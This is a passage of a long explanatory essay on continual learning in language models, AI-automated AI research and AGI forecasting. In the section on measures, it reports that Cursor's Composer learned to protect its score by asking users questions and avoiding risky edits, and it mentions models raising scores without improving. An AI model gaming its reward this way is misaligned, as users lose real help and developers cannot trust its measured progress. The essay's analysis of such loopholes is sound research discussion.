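Here η is the size of the step. Each g is a gradient, a list showing how the loss on one skill responds to each parameter, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. For a network with two parameters, η = 0.01, g_new = (3, −4) and g_old = (1, 2), the product is 3 − 8 = −5, so the old loss rises by 0.05 while the new loss falls by 0.25. If g_old were (4, 3), the product would be zero and the old skill would be unaffected. Pretraining mixes subjects together, so later examples soon repair any harm to one of them, but the harm can last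 if the old material stops appearing.

Large networks suffer less from forgetting. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* explains that older research mostly used small models trained on many tasks. In wider networks, the gradients for different tasks overlap less, and pretraining reduces forgetting further. The older results therefore exaggerate how much today's models forget.

The brain seems to deal with this problem by dividing the work between two regions. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes how the hippocampus quickly stores new memories in groups of neurons that hardly overlap, while the neocortex changes gradually, more like an artificial network. Language models have no equivalent of the hippocampus in their weights, though a file of notes does part of the same job.

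A learner has to change easily enough to take in new things (plasticity) without losing the old ones (stability), and more of one usually means less of the other. Baseten's *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* (2026) gives a version of this argument that it credits to Beren Millidge. Suppose one part of a network learns to send signal X for danger and another part learns to respond to X. If further training makes the first part send Y, the second part still responds only to X, and the connection fails although neither part has lost anything. On this account, the brain fixes the signals between its parts during childhood, and later learning has to work with them, which would explain why adults find new languages hard.

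Baseten concludes that continual learning gets harder the more a model knows, and that companies will therefore use thousands of specialised models, with another model sending each task to the right one. A model that handles only insurance claims, for example, has little else to forget. Baseten is building the infrastructure for serving such models, so it would profit if this prediction came true. The evidence on model size counts against a simple version of the argument, since the biggest models know the most yet forget less than smaller ones.

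### Hundreds of small updates

According to 张, O'Neill of Baseten said that repeatedly updating a model for one company or task leads to catastrophic forgetting after a few hundred small updates, whether the developer uses supervised fine-tuning or on-policy distillation. In on-policy distillation, a model writes its own attempts and a teacher model corrects them token by token. Reinforcement learning changes the weights much less, so it preserves general abilities better but can add only a little new knowledge.

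Experiments mostly agree with him about reinforcement learning. *RL's Razor* compared it with supervised fine-tuning at equal accuracy on the new task and found that it consistently forgot less. The amount of forgetting depended on how far training had moved the model's responses on the new task from those of the original model. The measure of distance is the KL divergence,

KL = Σ p · log(p/q)

where p is the original model's probability for a response and q is the trained model's. Suppose the original model solves a problem by method A in 30% of attempts and by method B in 1%, and fails in the other 69%. Reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what the model already does, so it might end at 90% for A, 3% for B and 7% failures. Fine-tuning on an expert who prefers B might end at 3% for A, 90% for B and 7% failures. Both versions now succeed 93% of the time, but the divergence is about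 1.2 for the first and 2.2 for the second.

Robots show the same difference. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) trained models that turn images and instructions into robot movements, one task after another. The models forgot little and could still learn when trained with reinforcement learning, but forgot heavily with supervised fine-tuning. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examined the internal circuits of a 3-billion-parameter language model trained on science questions. Reinforcement learning left more of the original circuits intact but took longer to learn the task, which fits O'Neill's remark about new knowledge. Slower learning is a serious drawback on the job, because much of what a new employee must learn is plain fact, such as who approves which expense.

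However, careless settings may cause much of the forgetting seen in fine-tuning. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) repeated earlier experiments with different learning rates (the size of each parameter change) and batch sizes (the number of examples per change). They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to use software tools and tested how well it kept abilities such as programming, following instructions and general knowledge. Compared with the setting that did best on the new task, a gentler one scored 1.03 points lower on that task but 9.27 points higher on the old abilities. In another experiment, fine-tuning with suitable settings matched reinforcement learning on the new task with essentially no loss of other abilities.

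Developers usually choose the settings that score best on the new task, which leads them to settings that damage what the model learned earlier. When Joshi and colleagues taught a model science and then tool use, an aggressive run scored 64.26% on tool use and would have looked like a success, but the model had lost much of the science. They recommend choosing settings by the gain on the new task plus the change on old ones. By that measure, the gentler setting is better by 8.24 points.

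These findings contradict the common view that only on-policy training can prevent forgetting, but they are compatible with *RL's Razor*, which also attributes forgetting to how far a model moves, not to the type of training itself. Taking small steps is one way to limit that distance.

Another remedy is to keep practising old tasks. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) has the current model answer a small sample of earlier prompts, keeps the good answers and mixes them into the next round of training. The study measures forgetting by backward transfer, the average change in a task's score from when the model has learned it to the end of the final round. For one 7-billion-parameter model, backward transfer was −13.93 without replay, −2.29 with 1% replay and −0.65 with 10%. The 1% version reduced forgetting by 46% compared with well-tuned ordinary replay.

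These experiments don't fully answer O'Neill, because they involve a handful of tasks and he was talking about hundreds of updates. If each update destroyed 0.1% of an old skill, 300 updates would destroy 26% of it, which would take about two months at Cursor's pace. A developer could easily miss the decline, since a test of 1,000 questions has a margin of error of more than two points and wouldn't detect a 0.1% loss between one version and the next. Comparing each new version with one from months earlier would reveal the decline if the tests covered that skill, but nobody can list every skill worth testing in a general model.

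### Learning from one session

Even if forgetting were solved, a model would still need to learn from the small amount of experience that one workplace offers. Baseten considers continual learning "essentially solved" for narrow tasks such as summarising documents, where a company collects thousands of examples and retrains when conditions change. It considers continual learning much harder for an employee's job, because nobody can list all the tasks in advance and a manager may give an instruction once and expect the employee to follow it for years.

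Self-distillation is one of the more promising proposals. It uses two copies of the same model, one that has the whole of a long session in its context and one that doesn't. The second copy attempts a task, and training moves its predictions towards those of the first:

loss = Σₜ KL( p(· | session, task, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ p(· | task, y₁…yₜ₋₁) )

Here y₁…yₜ₋₁ is what the second copy has written so far. In the invoice example, the copy that has seen the session might give a probability of 0.9 to asking for the purchase-order number, and the other copy 0.05. Training raises the second copy's probability until the model asks for the number without a reminder. Patel likes the method because it needs no automatic check of the result and provides a correction at every token, whereas reinforcement learning provides one reward for the whole attempt. Unlike naive fine-tuning on the transcript, it also avoids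 training the model to recite the session.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) used a related method to teach a model to solve programming problems. The model kept more of its other abilities than when it imitated its teacher's finished answers, and it balanced learning and forgetting better than with ordinary reinforcement learning. But Joshi and colleagues found that self-distillation can also cause severe forgetting under the wrong settings, though it tolerates poor settings better than fine-tuning does. O'Neill reports trouble with on-policy distillation over many updates. Self-distillation also can't teach a model anything the model failed to learn within the session.

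Patel suggests that a model could learn more from scarce experience by "dreaming", which means building a simulation of its workplace and practising there. EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari video games, would probably beat a human novice if both had two hours with an unfamiliar game, because it plays dozens of imagined games for each real step. Patel calls the idea speculative for language models, since an office is much harder to simulate than an Atari game.

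A model might also change its weights without any training. Liu (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave an open 27-billion-parameter model access to its own weights, its graded answers and a way to run itself. The model traced its errors to particular weights, edited them, tested the edits on practice problems and submitted only those that helped. Its accuracy on new problems rose by 6.6 points and never fell over eight consecutive sessions. Smaller models in one family either made no edit or damaged themselves. The method uses no gradients, but it still relies on graded practice problems. Eight sessions are also far fewer than the hundreds of updates after which O'Neill sees forgetting.

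### Ten thousand trainees

AI 2027, a 2025 forecast written as a story about a fictional AI company, describes a gradual route to continual learning. The company's model Agent-2 never really finishes training. Each day it gets new weights, trained partly on data that the previous day's version produced. If such updates are frequent enough and the model keeps its earlier skills, this retraining differs little from learning on the job.

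A comment under Patel's December 2025 essay, apparently by Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, defends this view. The commenter still thought it likely that developers would go from updating models every few months to every month and then every week, before AI-assisted research found a more human-like method, but expected this to take longer than in the scenario. The three researchers in Patel's September discussion expect a similar progression, from a new model every three months to one every hour, and would consider the problem really solved at that point.

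However, how often a model is retrained can't be the only test. Cursor is already close to updating Composer hourly, but Composer still learns mainly what its users have in common.

A rough calculation supports the comment's other argument, that many copies can make up for slow learning. Suppose a person needs 1,000 hours, about six months, to become good at a job, and a model needs 1,000 times as much experience, or a million hours. If 20,000 copies work around the clock and pool what they learn, they collect that experience in about two days. The company that owns the model then has a competent worker much sooner, even though the model learns far less from each hour than the person does.

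The comment makes an exception for tasks that many copies can't practise at once, such as winning a war, but many ordinary tasks are also hard to speed up this way. If a business decision takes three months to show results, running 20,000 copies doesn't shorten the wait, and a skill that needs twelve successive rounds of trial and correction still takes three years to learn. Copies in 20,000 different companies can also pool only the lessons that apply to more than one company. Only the few copies that work at a company know its particular customs, so the other copies do little to speed up learning them.

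Patel expects diminishing returns even for shared skills. The first 1,000 copies doing consulting work would learn a lot, the next 1,000 less, and the millionth might learn almost nothing new. In December he forecast that developers would release something they called continual learning in 2026, that it would be real progress, and that matching people at it would take another five to ten years. He compared it to in-context learning, which GPT-3 demonstrated in 2020 and which developers have kept improving since.

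### Sutton, Javed and de Freitas

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks the field went wrong when it separated learning from use. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast episode with his former student and co-founder, he says that "continual learning" should be a redundant phrase, since people and animals always learn as they act. He estimates that large language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence.

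Sutton and Javed's central argument is the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. An agent can therefore only approximate the world, and it has to keep updating its approximation. For example, suppose the true relationship is y = x², but the learner can store only a straight line. The best line has a slope of 2 near x = 1 and a slope of 10 near x = 5. No amount of earlier training can find a line that fits well everywhere, but a learner that keeps adjusting can always have one that fits well near its current position. Sutton and Javed also call synthetic data "a big mistake" because it comes from a model that is simpler than the world.

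Cursor's experience supports part of this. Its engineers found that their simulations left out the user, and they improved Composer by learning from real users. But they also say that simulated environments had worked very well until then, which is hard to reconcile with calling synthetic experience a mistake. The argument also doesn't establish how often the weights have to change. A model that gets new weights every five hours and adapts within its context in the meantime may keep up with most jobs if it has little to relearn, but it won't if every workplace requires a large change.

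As an alternative, Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn from their own experience throughout their lives. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" using the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm from his research group. It works like ordinary training, except that it keeps resetting a small fraction of the network's least useful units to maintain fresh capacity. In published experiments, fairly small networks trained this way stayed able to learn over long series of tasks. This is evidence about plasticity, the ability to keep learning, but a network can keep that ability while forgetting what it learned before. The company's goal is a mind with a trillion parameters that learns continually and runs on 20 watts, about what a human brain uses. It has not yet shown that the approach works at anything like that scale.

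Nando de Freitas, formerly of DeepMind, objects to training in stages. Backlist's *AI training is stuck in a Frankenstein multi-stage local minimum* summarises his proposal to replace pretraining, post-training, reinforcement learning and the surrounding tools with continual interaction and causal training. A local minimum is a solution that every small change makes worse, although a much better one exists further away. If developers are stuck in one, adding another stage will always look like the sensible next step. The past success of stages, which supports the accumulation claim, would then be little evidence of whether a different method would have done better.

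Interaction has one clear advantage over reading, which is that it lets a model test what causes what. A model that reads incident reports may notice that servers often recover after someone restarts them, but many would have recovered anyway. An agent that restarts some servers and leaves others alone can find out whether restarting helps. However, agents can already run such experiments during reinforcement learning or at work, so this advantage alone doesn't require developers to give up pretraining.

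An agent that learned only by interaction would also need a way to get started, as would one trained with the reward-based pretraining that Han and colleagues propose. Pretraining on text makes today's agents competent enough to do useful work from the first day. Patel's plan for continual learning depends on this, because agents would learn from real work, and customers will only give real work to an agent that is already worth employing.

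## Could specialised training produce an AI researcher that finds what is missing?

AI is already speeding up AI research. By the best outside estimate, Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before, and AI probably accounts for most of the difference. If this continues, developers may be able to train a model to be an excellent AI researcher and have it look for a way for models to learn a job as a person does, instead of finding one themselves. So far, though, people choose the problems and AI helps to solve them. The evidence that AI can improve known methods quickly is much stronger than the evidence that it can find a new way of learning.

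### From checkable tasks to general ability

The automation claim takes four steps to get from today's training to AGI, and each of them could fail.

| Step | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| AI research has measures of success that a program can check. | The measures leave out the ability that models lack, or a model raises its score without improving. |
| Models trained on checkable tasks become very good at AI research. | They get good at writing code and running experiments but not at deciding what to investigate. |
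| These models speed up the search for better learning methods. | There is too little computing power to test their ideas, or small tests give misleading results. |
| The methods they find produce general ability. | They find cheaper ways to train the same kind of model, with the same weaknesses. |

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* discusses a more extreme possibility, recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic says this hasn't happened and is not inevitable. The automation claim could hold even if people still chose directions and approved results, as long as AI did enough of the work to find a method they would otherwise have missed or found much later.

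At a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), experts disagreed about how much AI would change research. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that some saw the use of AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools, while others thought it could accelerate progress dramatically. Most of the evidence has appeared since then.

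### Patel's change of mind

In December 2025, Dwarkesh Patel doubted that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could discover how to build a machine with that ability.

Progress in mathematics did much to change Patel's mind. He recalls asking Dario Amodei two years ago why language models, with their knowledge of so many fields, didn't connect ideas across them and make discoveries. They now do this in mathematics, where they have settled hundreds of research problems even though they still need far more experience than a person to learn something new.

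Patel thinks AI research suits such models even better. Mathematicians want understanding, so settling an obscure conjecture is worth little to them unless it leads to new theory. AI companies want a training recipe that works, even if no one can explain why. If a model tried a thousand small changes to a recipe and found ten that helped, the company would have a better product.

Patel's example is the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. By then, many researchers had identified attention, which lets a network relate distant parts of a text, as a way to train in parallel and handle longer sequences. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues in an unfinished essay that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. Patel takes this as a sign that progress in AI often comes from persistence and from combining related ideas, both strengths that models have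 shown in mathematics.

The right combination of ideas is easier to see in hindsight than it was in 2015, when it was one of a great many. But an automated researcher could try many combinations, provided that a test needing little computing showed which was best. The transformer would probably have passed such a test, since Gundlach and colleagues found that it cut the computing needed about eightfold even at the lower of two performance levels they measured in small models.

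Patel's older objection is weaker than it looks, because a designer doesn't need the ability it designs. The people who built AlphaZero couldn't play Go at its level. But a practical version of the objection remains. Research is a job, and good researchers learn things on the job, such as which results to distrust and which of last year's failures deserve another try. Patel still says that GPT-6 can't replace his video editor. If the best AI research depends as heavily on this kind of learning as video editing does, models lack something they need to do it. Research does have the advantage that much of its history is recorded in code, logs and papers, which a model can read.

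Patel now thinks that narrow ability would be enough. He answers his critics by pointing out that GPT-6 is also narrow, yet does practically everything far better than GPT-3. He expects automated research to make as much progress in one year as separates those two models, and to produce models that are general in the way people are. This comparison leaves out the vast increase in computing power used to train GPT-3's successors. That increase has contributed more to progress than better methods have, so faster research alone would reproduce only part of the improvement.

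### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The estimate that Anthropic's pace has doubled comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR reached it. From August to October, a METR team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff worked inside the company. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the analysis.

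The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

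According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's unreleased models make it hard to argue that the company made one big jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Someone who looked only at public models could still argue this. The speed-up was higher than some well-informed people had expected, including Ryan Greenblatt, who had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

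METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace is 1.9 times what it was, AI would have added about 0.7 times the old pace and everything else about 0.2. METR calls this judgement substantially uncertain, but it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

A rival explanation is that Anthropic's pace doubled in late 2025 because the company scaled up reinforcement learning, as OpenAI had done a year earlier. METR agrees that causes other than AI probably influenced the change. To attribute most of the acceleration a year later to AI, METR has to assume that those causes have faded while AI's contribution has grown. That is quite possible, since Anthropic's researchers used AI far more in 2026, but outsiders can't check it. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates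 of algorithmic progress and an analysis of bottlenecks.

The assessment covers well-specified tasks, where benchmarks work best, and METR is unsure how closely the scores track real-world ability. It also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers at Anthropic reported "signs of life" there. In November, METR evaluated public models on skills relevant to AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these skills are also becoming harder to measure, so later estimates of the speed-up may be less certain than this one.

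### What the agents do

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that the public should be able to follow the share of research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. For the first of these, the company reported that Claude leads about 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February.

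IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how much AI contributes to each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator graded the result on a scale from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. Claude counts as leading a task if it can do most of the work from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. More than 90% of the work involved at least collaboration between Claude and a person, but none of it reached full autonomy.

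A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is hard to dismiss, even though Claude did the grading. But it doesn't mean that research became 26% faster or that Claude leads the most important parts, because a company could hand over a quarter of its tasks and still be delayed by the same few decisions.

OpenAI's figures show a similar rise in use. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the median researcher used agents only modestly at the start of the year. By mid-August, the median was more than $600 worth a day at the prices customers pay, and the 90th percentile was more than $7,000. Patel puts the heaviest users at around $1,000 a day at the start of the summer, so their use rose about sevenfold in three months. That fits Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. OpenAI's research organisation was now using 3.1 hours of agent work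 for every hour of human work. Before June, agents had worked fewer total hours than humans.

These numbers measure the inputs to research, so an agent that runs for eight hours and fails still counts as a full day. OpenAI therefore also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks with a known outcome. Success rates rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. But a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

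*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports figures that OpenAI published in November. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). A research project usually needs many kinds of task, so its pace also depends on the tasks agents do badly.

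OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by phase of research, from deciding what to work on, through design, coding and experiments, to communicating results. Output grew in every phase between January and August, but high-level planning remained a tiny part of the total. OpenAI says people still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. The effect on routine work is clearer, as several teams that held office hours to help colleagues with failing experiments saw attendance fall, and one team stopped holding them.

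### Eight times the code

Speeding up one part of research speeds up the whole by less. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, five for writing code and five for everything else, such as planning, waiting for experiments and interpreting them. If agents make the coding eight times as fast, the project takes 5.6 weeks and research goes 1.8 times as fast. If coding took no time at all, the project would still take five weeks, so research would go only twice as fast.

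Researchers can also change how they work, and code that costs less to write may be worth writing in larger amounts. Anthropic reported that its contributors each merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In July METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) tried to work out what this meant for research, starting from a standard formula in economics:

Y = qₙ^β · qₒ^(1−β)

Y is a researcher's total output, qₙ is the amount of code, qₒ is the amount of other work, and β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. If β is one half and code rises eightfold while other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

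This formula assumes a particular balance between code and other work. If code can easily replace other work, a researcher might run more experiments instead of thinking longer about which to run. If it can't, extra code soon becomes useless. Kwa tested a range of assumptions about how easily code can replace other work, which he represented as σ.

| σ | Speed-up of coding needed to explain eight times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Rise in a researcher's output |
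|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (hard to replace) | 23-fold | 17% | 2.75-fold |
| 1 (the formula above) | 8-fold | 50% | 2.83-fold |
| 2 (easy to replace) | 4.8-fold | 83% | 2.91-fold |

The final column barely changes. If other work is hard to replace with code, researchers move their time away from coding, so only an enormous coding speed-up could explain the eightfold rise in code, and that speed-up frees a lot of time. If other work is easy to replace, they spend more time coding, and a smaller speed-up is enough to explain the rise. The ten-week example corresponds to σ = 0, where every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Code could then at most double, so an eightfold rise rules out σ = 0, as long as a line of code is as useful as it used to be.

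The extra code may well be worth less than its volume suggests. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers who were allowed to use AI wrote about 1.8 times as many lines for comparable tasks, though the true figure could be from 1.2 to 2.6. Dividing by 1.8 reduces an eightfold increase in code to a 4.4-fold one, and in a more detailed version of Kwa's model, researchers' output then rises only about twofold. People also use AI to write things they wouldn't have bothered with before. Kwa's colleagues, for example, have built a web page for watching their agents and redone a project's entire statistics for one check. For this reason, METR (2026) surveyed people who use AI at work and asked separately how much faster they worked and how much more valuable their work was. Kwa's central estimate is that researchers produce about 2.5 times as much, but others at METR disagree with it.

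Asking researchers directly is not much better. In the 2025 trial, developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. METR (2026) also criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample and how it framed its questions. The later survey Kwa cites, in which the median respondent at Anthropic claimed four times the output, deserves similar caution.

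A company's overall progress also depends on computing power. Kwa uses an approximation from Greenblatt:

overall speed-up = (researcher speed-up)^0.55 × (growth in computing)^0.45

If researchers become 2.83 times as productive but computing stays constant, research as a whole goes about 1.8 times as fast. This is close to METR's later estimate of about two, though the two calculations measure different things and the exponents are rough. For research to go ten times as fast on the same computers, researchers would have to become about 66 times as productive.

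### Too few chips for too many ideas

AI experiments need chips, so a company with many automated researchers may run out of chips long before it runs out of ideas. In August 2026, new security rules restricted work on OpenAI's Astra model, and GPU use for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59% in a week. Researchers shifted work to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. They apparently already had plenty of worthwhile experiments waiting for chips, and any further ideas would mainly have added to that backlog.

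One reply is that a better researcher needs fewer experiments. If half of a laboratory's experiments test ideas that an expert would have rejected in advance, an AI with an expert's judgement could double the useful results from the same chips. That gain depends on judgement, which is the ability agents have so far shown least.

By Kwa's figures, computing power also triples each year, which under the formula above makes research about 1.6 times as fast each year even if researchers get no better. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This supports the automation claim, but Anthropic redacted the details of the bottlenecks.

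### Methods that pay off only at scale

Some improvements help much more in large training runs than in small ones. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. It might improve efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ FLOPs and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵ FLOPs.

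This matters for forecasts that AI could keep accelerating its own progress without more hardware. Many such forecasts depend on a ratio:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

If r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency supplies enough extra AI labour for the next doubling to come sooner. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. Past estimates of r may be too high because companies kept building larger computers, which made their new methods look better than they would have on smaller computers.

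In one of Davidson's examples, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOPs in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOPs to match the 2026 model, so the new methods seem 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company used the new methods with only 10²⁵ FLOPs, the old methods might match the result with 2.5 × 10²⁵, a gain of only 2.5 times. If research inputs tripled that year, dividing the logarithm of each gain by the logarithm of 3 gives an r of 1.10 for the first calculation and 0.83 for the second. The correction would turn a forecast of accelerating progress into one of slowing progress.

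Davidson expects the real correction to be small, because companies probably compare their methods every few months and computing grows too little in that time to inflate the measured gain by much. This is a guess about what companies do internally, and Davidson asks them to publish the data that would settle it.

Scale causes a separate problem for the search, which more frequent measurement doesn't solve. Some methods that help in large training runs give no benefit, or even do harm, in small ones. An automated researcher that tested thousands of ideas in small runs would discard these methods, and no company can afford thousands of full-sized runs. The transformer would have survived such a selection, but the missing way of learning might not. Researchers can partly get around this by testing each idea at several small sizes and choosing those whose advantage grows with size, but this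 works only if the advantage appears at sizes they can afford.

The automation claim doesn't require r to be above 1. AI could find the missing method during a year of ordinary progress, and an explosion in efficiency might produce only much cheaper versions of current models.

### Deciding what to measure

Cindy Wu objected on X that Patel had skipped the hard part, which is defining a measure so that a model can't raise its score without getting better. Cursor's Composer, for example, learned to protect its score by asking users questions instead of making risky edits. Wu calls turning vague ideas into measures without such loopholes "most of the game of making AGI", and says it takes data and environments that Patel assumes AI will produce.

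Patel answers that AI research already has good measures, such as pretraining loss on unseen text. He also suggests measuring how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen, or how quickly one trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He thinks a real advance will show up on many such measures at once, because better learning methods tend to be general. Researchers invented the transformer for translation and developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programs, and both proved useful in many other fields.

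These examples are the successes, and many other methods have raised one score but done little elsewhere. Maths training, for example, did little for logic puzzles. Improvement on several unrelated measures would be harder to fake, so that part of Patel's answer seems right. Unseen games are also a reasonable stand-in for learning on the job, since a trial takes hours while a new employee takes months to settle in. But a model could learn new games very quickly and still be slow to learn what a particular manager wants.

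Patel's argument about data relies on his study with Han, in which they found that the public datasets improved mainly through better filtering and synthetic text. That work requires only expertise in machine learning, so an AI with that expertise could take it over. The study offers less evidence about post-training, where companies pay lawyers and doctors to write tasks and graders. If AI must learn from such people to become general, an automated researcher would still have to wait for them.

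### Questions nobody has asked yet

Toby Ord argues that proof is only part of mathematics, because mathematicians also decide what is worth proving and invent the concepts that make it provable. Ord writes of today's AI systems that "there is currently very little evidence that they can ask powerful questions". Patel accepts this but counters that AI solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics without that ability, and that deep learning has advanced for fifteen years without much new theory.

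That answer works for improving a known kind of model. Charlie O'Neill of Baseten raises the harder case of a change of paradigm, which has no preset goal. Suppose, for example, that in 2023 OpenAI had told an automated researcher to lower pretraining loss. It might have found a better optimiser or cleaner data, but it would have had no reason to teach a model to think at length before answering, because that doesn't lower the loss. If OpenAI had told it to raise scores in mathematics, it could have found reasoning models, but people had to see that this goal was the more useful one.

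In reply, Patel suggests choosing goals that don't depend on the method, such as how fast a model learns a new game. Chollet's measure of skill acquisition would serve as such a goal for the ability discussed here, and an automated researcher could try to improve a model's score on it without knowing in advance what the solution looks like.

A search for new methods can fail even when it has a goal, much as a model in reinforcement learning learns nothing from a problem on which all its attempts fail. If every candidate method learns unfamiliar games thousands of times more slowly than a person, small differences between them may not show which idea would close the gap. A radically different method may even score worse at first than the one it will later replace, because thousands of researchers have spent years refining the current method. Human researchers have sometimes kept working on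 such ideas for years despite poor results, as some did with neural networks, which spent decades out of favour.

The automation claim would have strong support if an AI designed a method that learned new games about as quickly as a person does, and then learned office work from similarly little experience. Another doubling in how fast benchmark scores rise would be weaker evidence, because existing methods could produce it.

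## How do forecasters judge a claim that a training stage is near the last step?

Forecasters test such claims in four main ways. They list what still stands between current models and AGI, extend past trends, check how earlier claims of the same kind turned out, and compare test scores with what people get done using the models. None of these methods can confirm in advance that a stage is the last one. A jump in benchmark scores is weak evidence that it is, because earlier stages produced such jumps too. Published forecasts for the arrival of AGI and of still more capable AI range from 2027 to the next century, partly because they predict different events.

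### Listing the remaining obstacles

In September 2026, Patel asked three researchers for the most likely technical reason why superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly everything, might still be missing in 2036. Beren Millidge suggested that models might master everything people put into a benchmark or an environment and still fail in the real world, though he thought this unlikely. John Schulman said that weak judgement and poor self-checking could keep holding research back, however much code the models write. Charlie O'Neill wondered how far a transformer trained with reinforcement learning is from the best learner that could run on a chip. He doubted that any number of current models could discover the missing step if the gap is too large.

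A forecaster can turn such a list into a probability by estimating how likely each obstacle is to fall by a given date. In an invented example, three obstacles remain: learning from few examples, retaining what was learned, and judging one's own work. Each has a 60% chance of falling within three years. If they are independent, the chance that all three fall is

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216

or about 22%. If a single discovery would remove all three and nothing else would remove any, the chance is 60%. An intermediate case is also possible. If solving the first raised the chance of solving the second to 80%, and solving both raised the chance for the third to 90%, the answer would be 43%.

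Two forecasters can agree on the chance of overcoming each obstacle and still differ almost threefold on the chance of overcoming them all. If the obstacles were independent, each would need an 84% chance of being overcome for the combined chance to reach 60%. O'Neill's answer suggests that the obstacles are strongly dependent, since a better kind of learner might solve several at once.

The list can also be wrong. If it missed a fourth independent obstacle, the 22% would fall to 13%. It may also include things that the event doesn't require. For example, someone forecasting only the automation of office work can leave out physical tasks. In *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, one speaker is cautious because AI has made slow progress in acting independently, using common sense and doing routine physical work, some of which may be deeply complex products of evolution. The other speaker,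 Matthew Barnett, thinks more computing and data might close the remaining gaps fairly quickly.

### Extending a trend

A trend lets a forecaster skip the obstacles and ask only how fast models have been improving. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, call METR's time horizon the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding. The three belong to the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length means how long a skilled person would need. If the horizon keeps doubling every d months,

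months remaining = d · log₂(H_target / H_now)

Here H_now is the present horizon and H_target is the horizon that the event requires. Suppose, with invented starting figures, that the present horizon is 8 hours and the target is three working years, or 6,000 hours. At 5.5 months per doubling, models would reach the target in about 53 months. At 4 months per doubling, they would take about 38 months, or 32 if the target were one working year.

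Kokotajlo made both changes in April. He shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 because METR had updated its measurements and new models had stayed on the fast trend that began in 2024. He also lowered the required horizon, at 80% success, from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Nobody can yet check his judgement of the required horizon, whereas the doubling time is estimated from data. Along with other changes, the two revisions moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

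By August the team was describing this as a huge weakness. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They prefer to extend coding uplift, u, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they assume that u − 1 grows exponentially:

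months remaining = d · log₂((u_target − 1) / (u_now − 1))

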